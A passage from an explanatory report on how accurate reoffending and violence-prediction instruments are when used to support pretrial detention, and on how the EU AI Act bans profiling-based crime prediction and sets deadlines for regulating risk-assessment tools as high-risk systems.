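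Opponents of the instruments compare them with a standard of proof. To detain a defendant as dangerous, US federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that no release conditions would keep the public safe, and federal judges surveyed put that standard at about 75% on average. Pollanen calculates that a violence flag is right only 8% to 17% of the time at base rates of 2% to 5%. The comparison is an analogy, since the law does not specify how likely a future crime must be. Pollanen recommends that courts not use a label to support high-confidence detention decisions if it is right less than 20% of the time.

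These positions are more compatible than they appear. Pollanen's formula also applies to human judgement, so a judge who detains people for predicted violence without an instrument needs an equally implausible likelihood ratio to be right half the time. Low accuracy is therefore a reason to detain fewer people for predicted violence, not to rely on intuition instead. An instrument that predicts violence better than judges do might still be far too inaccurate to justify detention.

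In the example with 1,000 defendants, 899 were not flagged, and 98% of them had no violent arrest. That is barely higher than the 97% for the whole group, so the base rate alone is a strong argument for release. Researchers can test today whether an instrument beats a judge, and the answer doesn't depend on what causes the ceiling. The cause matters, though, to anyone who hopes a future instrument will meet the legal standard.

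### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some predictions of crime and regulates others as high-risk. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The European Commission's *Recital 42* page bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, which requires judging people on what they have actually done. The ban applies regardless of accuracy, so a system with an AUC of 0.95 would still be illegal if it relied only on profiling.

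The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is narrow. The ban probably doesn't cover an instrument that uses recorded convictions and supports an assessment by staff. myctrl.tools' *Article 5.1(d)* also reproduces an exception for systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

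Most reoffending instruments that count as AI fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced by Springlex, includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, provided the systems do not rely solely on profiling. The European Commission also discusses a system for criminal courts in its guidance on classification. A simple points checklist might not count as an AI system, and the Commission has published separate guidelines on that definition.

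The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and requires their providers to keep monitoring them. It sets no minimum AUC, so an instrument with an AUC of 0.70 could comply. But its provider would have to show that this is appropriate for the decision in question, which is much harder for detention than for an offer of treatment.

Agencies have more time to prepare than the original law gave them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the amendment's most consequential change. The rules for uses on the high-risk list, which includes predicting reoffending, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's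 *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The technical standards meant to explain how to comply are also late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Systems already in use may have a different deadline. The original *Article 111* gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make their high-risk systems comply, but that version predates the amendment, so an agency with an older instrument such as RisCanvi would need to check the current text.
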